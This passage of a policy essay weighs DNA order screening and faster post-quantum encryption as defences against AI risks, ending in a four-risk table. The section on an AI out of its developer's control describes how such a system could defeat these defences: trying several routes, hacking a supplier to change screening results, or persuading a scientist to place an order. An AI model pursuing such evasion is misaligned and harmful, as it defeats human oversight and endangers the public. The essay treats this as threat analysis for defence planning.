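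American federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the rest. Few private organisations seem close to making these changes. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes the head of the security company Artemis, who says that 95% of his customers' certificates, the files that prove a website or device is genuine, still use one common form of RSA and that none are post-quantum. Because his company sells security products, his customers may not be typical, and he has an interest in raising alarm.

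A bank that has changed its encryption is protected against attackers using any company's model, as long as the mathematics behind the new encryption is sound. But the early warning depended on who built the AI, because the companies that made the discoveries told the government before criminals are known to have made them. A less careful developer might have published the discoveries or sold them. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, suggests that some AI discoveries could have terrifying consequences if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead.

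### Whether these defences can backfire

Neither DNA screening nor better encryption has the side effects that make a pause or an export control hard to judge. A country that screens DNA orders does not give up any of its lead in AI, make anyone's models stronger, or decide who may use a powerful model, and its neighbours have no reason to feel threatened. Better encryption has much the same advantages. Both defences would be useful even if AI progress stopped, since people could still attempt biological attacks and build quantum computers.

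These defences could still make AI developers less careful. A company that believes DNA suppliers will catch would-be attackers may see less need for strict safeguards against biological misuse, which would be another case of risk compensation. No frontier developer appears to have given this as a reason for releasing a model with weaker safeguards, but a company would be unlikely to admit it publicly.

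Risk compensation does the most harm when people overestimate the defence. In the earlier example, a developer might assume that attackers choose suppliers at random and conclude that screening stops 72% of them. If it then loosened its safeguards and attempts doubled, it would expect successful attacks to fall to 56% of their number before screening (2 × 0.28). But if half of the attackers know which suppliers don't screen, screening stops only 36%, and successful attacks rise to 128% of that number (2 × 0.64). The screening software gave similar false reassurance until Wittmann and colleagues tested it. Regular outside tests with published results are a cheap way to prevent this, and AI companies should add screening to their own safeguards, not replace them with it.

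Screening also creates records of which scientists order which genes. A government could use them to watch researchers it distrusts, and a competitor could learn what a company is developing. This harms privacy, though the records would add little to the power of a state that already monitors phones and bank accounts. Suppliers can reduce the problem by using free software from SecureDNA, a non-profit, which checks sequences in encrypted form so that SecureDNA does not learn what the customer ordered. Stronger encryption mostly makes surveillance harder, because it also protects people from their own governments.

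Finding a weakness in a defence can help attackers too. Wittmann and colleagues had the screening software repaired before they published, and kept their most sensitive details out of the paper. An international biosecurity organisation decides which researchers may see those details. This approach worked because a handful of companies make the software and could update it quickly.

The cryptography warning was harder to handle because almost every organisation uses encryption. If the agencies named the weak methods, attackers would know where to look long before most organisations had replaced them. The agencies kept the methods secret, which left everyone else to guess which systems to fix first. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that went into correcting the dates in old software before 2000. Mistakes could take hospitals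 or air traffic systems offline. Some devices also have their cryptography built in at the factory, so owners would have to replace the whole device.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations not to change their plans in response to the rumours about RSA or Anthropic's papers. It still wants them to move their most important systems by 2031 and everything else by 2035, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The American and British positions are closer than they sound, because both want organisations to start with high-priority systems and make encryption methods easy to replace. Making encryption easy to replace would still be useful if AI later found a flaw in the new standards.

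### Against an AI that its developer has lost control of

These defences do much less to prevent loss of control. They block particular routes to harm that people have anticipated. A small group of attackers may have the skill and money to try only one route, and a defence that blocks it 90% of the time leaves them a 10% chance. An AI system that could try five routes, each with an equally good defence, would have a 41% chance of getting through at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). A system more capable than the people defending against it might also find routes that nobody had thought to block.

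An AI out of its developer's control could also attack or bypass these defences. It might break into a supplier's computers and change the screening results, or persuade a trusted scientist to place an order. Encryption protects a message travelling between two computers, but not from an AI that controls one of them or has stolen the password. Neither screening nor encryption would return control of the AI to its developer.

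These defences could still give people some warning. A refused order might alert the authorities to a plan early, and secure communications would help them respond without the AI reading their messages. These benefits are most plausible against an AI only somewhat better than people at planning, and they shrink as the AI becomes more capable.

The two defences are even less relevant to a company or government that uses AI to take power. For example, a ruling party could replace its soldiers with obedient machines without ordering a virus by mail or breaking a code.

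### Four-risk account

The table covers a country that requires DNA screening and speeds up its move to post-quantum encryption. "Rivals follow" means that every other country with DNA suppliers or frontier developers, including China, does the same. The last two columns separate confidence about whether these measures raise or lower risk from the likely size of the effect.

| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow | How sure the sign is | How large the effect is |
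|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Probably falls slightly, because an AI out of control has fewer easy ways to do harm | Changes little, because the AI can use suppliers and systems elsewhere | Fairly sure | Very small against a highly capable system |
| Misuse | Falls, because attackers cannot turn to a supplier that does not screen, and stolen data is harder to read | Falls slightly, because attackers at home face more obstacles but can still order abroad | Very sure, unless developers overrate the defences and loosen their safeguards | Unknown for biology: small if AI adds little to what attackers can do, large if it adds a lot |
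| Concentration of power | Changes little: screening creates new records, but encryption limits spying | Changes little, for the same reason | Not sure which of the two effects is larger | Very small |
| War between states | Changes little, although states find it harder to steal each other's secrets | Changes little, because neither defence threatens another country | Not sure, since governments that know less about each other may feel safer or more suspicious | Very small |
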